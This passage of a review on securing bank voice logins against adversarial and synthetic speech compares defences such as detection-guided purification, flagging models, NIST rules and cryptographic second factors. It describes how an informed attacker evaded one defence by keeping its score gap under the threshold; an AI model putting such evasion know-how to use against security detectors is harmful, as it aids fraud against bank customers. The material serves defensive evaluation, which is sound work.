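Kayhan and Yan therefore purify strongly only when a recording looks suspicious. Their method, detection-guided adaptive purification (DGAP), has three steps:

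1. Purify the recording lightly, and subtract the detector's score for the purified version from its score for the original. A higher score means "more genuine".
2. Compare this gap with a threshold, which is the average gap on unattacked recordings plus a chosen number of standard deviations.
3. If the gap is above the threshold, purify the original strongly and score the result. Otherwise, use the original score.

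The method works because even light purification weakens a successful perturbation, which lowers the attacked recording's score, while the score of an unattacked recording barely changes. Kayhan and Yan also trained the diffusion model on both genuine and fake speech to make it less likely to turn fakes into genuine-sounding speech.

The test of DGAP used 600 fake and 600 genuine recordings from the 2019 evaluation set. Averaged over three attacks (two forms of PGD, plus C&W), DGAP lowered AASIST's EER from 52.6% to 3.8%, but Res-TSSDNet's only from 48.7% to 18.8%. DGAP's settings had been chosen using the same three attacks on other recordings, so the test doesn't show how it handles an unfamiliar kind of attack. DGAP also keeps the original phases when it rebuilds the waveform, so an attacker might be able to hide a perturbation in them, and none of the three attacks concentrated on phase.

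### Attacking the detector through the added step

Kayhan and Yan then let the attacker optimise against each defence, an adaptive test that Wu and colleagues' smoothing experiment lacked. The table gives AASIST's EERs in per cent under PGD with a waveform budget of 0.005. DiffPure is a diffusion method that purifies every recording to the same degree.

| Defence | No attack | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attack computed through the defence |
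|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 61.92 | 64.17 |
| Quantisation | 4.08 | 4.08 | 16.67 |
| Band-pass filter | 2.58 | 8.75 | 23.33 |
| Added noise | 9.83 | 18.83 | 26.67 |
| Randomised smoothing | 14.42 | 18.42 | 32.50 |
| DiffPure | 4.11 | 9.17 | 26.67 |
| DGAP | 1.83 | 4.25 | 25.00 |

DGAP's EER rose almost sixfold when the attacker took the defence into account. Attacks made without knowledge of DGAP had triggered strong purification for 93% of the fakes. The informed attacker kept the gap just below the threshold, and only a third of the fakes triggered strong purification. DGAP still did far better than no defence and did almost no harm to unattacked speech, but simple quantisation had a lower EER than DGAP under the informed attack.

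The last column comes from only 120 fakes and 120 genuine recordings, so a difference of one or two points between defences means little. On RawGAT-ST, DGAP had the lowest EER under attack, at 13.33%, but the undefended detector's EER was only 23.33%.

The informed attack was probably too weak. It took 20 steps, averaged over eight random runs per step, and treated the defence as if it left the audio unchanged when computing gradients. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that more steps or more averaging might do more damage. By comparison, Chen and colleagues used 275 runs against a random defence for speaker recognition.

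The EER also misses much of the danger at a real login, where the bank has set its threshold in advance. On the undefended RawGAT-ST, 73.2% of the fakes in the first PGD test passed the preset threshold, although the EER was only 21.04%. A bank would need to know how many attacked fakes pass its preset threshold with DGAP in place, but Kayhan and Yan report only EERs for that case.

DGAP is also slow. With AASIST on one professional graphics processor, it took an average of 8.23 seconds to process an unattacked recording, a rate of about 10,500 logins a day. About one in twenty of these recordings triggered strong purification and took about 48 seconds.

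Kayhan and Yan compare DGAP with nine other defences, but not with an adversarially trained detector. The two might work well together, since purification could remove part of a perturbation and training could make the detector less sensitive to the rest. But if adversarial training makes a detector's score change less under small perturbations, it may also shrink the gap that DGAP relies on. A developer would have to choose a new threshold for the trained detector and test the combination by attacking it as a single system.

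Cleaning the audio can also help customers on poor lines. Li and colleagues found that speech enhancement at the time of use improved detection on audio with ordinary corruptions, but they didn't test it on adversarial audio.

### A second model that flags altered audio

A bank can use a separate model to flag a recording as altered instead of repairing it. In their 2023 review of defences, Wu and colleagues divide such models into those that learn from examples of attacks and those that look for inconsistencies. Most of the work they review protects speaker verifiers.

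Models that learn from examples, like adversarial training, can miss attacks unlike those they were trained on. X. Li and colleagues trained a model in 2020 to separate adversarial recordings from unaltered ones, and it failed to detect adversarial recordings made with algorithms absent from its training. SHIELD, described earlier, also learns to recognise traces that attack generators leave.

The second group tests whether a harmless change to the recording changes the score too much. One method rebuilds the recording with a vocoder and compares the verifier's scores before and after. An unaltered recording still sounds like the same person, so its score hardly changes, while an adversarial recording's score changes a lot. Another method hides the high frequencies and makes the same comparison. DGAP applies this idea to a spoofing detector. A vocoder would be a poor choice there because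 it adds traces of synthesis to genuine speech. A check based on the verifier's score may miss perturbations that target only the detector.

Peng and colleagues instead used two verifiers, one that attackers could study and a more robust one that they could not. The two gave similar results on unaltered speech, so a large disagreement suggested an attack. A bank could do the same with an ordinary spoofing detector and an adversarially trained one. The ordinary detector would keep its accuracy on most calls, and disagreement would trigger another check. However, Kawa and colleagues' LCNN made many more errors on unattacked speech after adversarial training, and such errors would cause false alarms.

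False alarms also add up when either model can reject a caller. If the detector rejects 2% of genuine customers and the flagging model independently rejects 5%, the combined system rejects 6.9% of them (1 − 0.98 × 0.95).

### The US guidelines rule out voice

All of these additions assume that voice is a reasonable way to log in, but NIST (2025), the US standards agency, disagrees. In the authentication volume of its *Digital Identity Guidelines*, whose fourth revision was released in July, NIST writes that "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used," with no exception for systems that have a good spoofing detector.

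The guidelines are for US government systems, so they don't bind a private bank, but they do affect companies that want to be certified against them. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has published criteria for the new authentication volume.

NIST limits the use of all biometrics partly because a low rate of false matches between strangers doesn't account for active impersonation, and partly because others can often obtain a person's biometric traits without consent. Its guidelines allow other biometrics, such as fingerprints, only together with a physical authenticator (something the customer has), and they require an alternative that uses no biometrics.

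A bank that keeps voice login could still make it safer by following some of NIST's detailed rules. For systems that detect spoofing, NIST allows ten consecutive failures before it requires delays, and at most 100 before the biometric login is disabled. A bank would want a much lower limit than 100. Against a detector that accepts 1% of fakes, a limit of five attempts would cut the attacker's chance of success from the 63% calculated earlier to 5%. Any limit helps little if the attacker can practise on a copy of the detector.

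NIST also requires systems that compare biometrics centrally to authenticate the microphone or device before it captures the sample. This makes it harder to inject an audio file. An ordinary telephone call doesn't include this check, but a bank's app could. The attacker might then have to play the fake aloud, which often spoils adversarial perturbations. But Müller and colleagues showed in their replay experiment that playback can also hide traces of synthesis, so the detector still needs training on replayed speech.

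### What a second factor adds

A second factor requires proof other than the customer's voice. Suppose the bank's app keeps a private cryptographic key on the customer's phone. At each login, the bank sends a new random number, the phone signs it with the key, and the bank checks the signature. An attacker who imitates the voice perfectly still can't produce the signature without the key.

Requiring a random number to be signed with the customer's key at each login removes several risks that detector training can't. The signature doesn't depend on how the caller sounds, so it still works if a future synthesiser leaves no usable traces. Rehearsing on a stolen copy of the detector doesn't help an attacker produce the signature, because the random number doesn't exist until the login begins. The bank can also cancel a key and issue another, which it can't do with a customer's voice once an attacker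 has a recording.

Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 accounts with fakes that pass the voice check 5% of the time. If the bank checks only the voice, he gets into about 50 accounts. If the bank also requires the key on the customer's phone, and he controls the phones of only one in 1,000 customers, he gets into at most about one account, however good the fakes are.

Second factors differ in how well they resist phishing. NIST doesn't count one-time codes that the customer types in as phishing-resistant, because a fraudster can ask for the code and immediately pass it on to the bank. It also restricts codes sent over the public telephone network. Stronger methods use a key to sign a response tied to the bank's own website or connection, so a response given to an impostor doesn't work at the bank. The bank must also protect its procedure for replacing a lost phone. If a caller can register a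 new phone by voice alone, an attacker can do the same and bypass the key.

With a good second factor, the bank relies less on the voice check. The voice check may still stop a thief who has the phone but no recording of its owner, although a PIN or fingerprint check on the phone can do that too. The bank could then use the spoofing detector as a fraud alarm that prompts an extra check. False alarms would delay customers instead of locking them out, so the bank could accept a detector that is more robust but less accurate on ordinary speech.

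### Fraud with the real customer on the line

Recent warnings from banks concern a different use of fake voices. In October, Ashok Chandra, head of India's state-run Punjab National Bank, warned that fraudsters may imitate relatives or friends, invent an emergency and ask for an urgent transfer (IANS, *PNB warns customers against AI voice cloning, deepfake frauds*, 2026). The same month, McConvey's *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (2026) reported that fraudsters had used AI impersonation to steal €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram.

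Regulation may be slow to help. Jakimenko (2026) argues in *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks* that the European Union's AI Act lacks needed rules on identity verification.

When a clone of a relative's voice persuades a customer to send money, the customer logs in with their own voice and the right phone. The detector correctly accepts the speech and the phone's signature is valid, so neither defence prevents the loss. The bank has to catch this fraud at the payment stage, for example by delaying an unusual transfer until the customer has confirmed the request with the relative on a known number.
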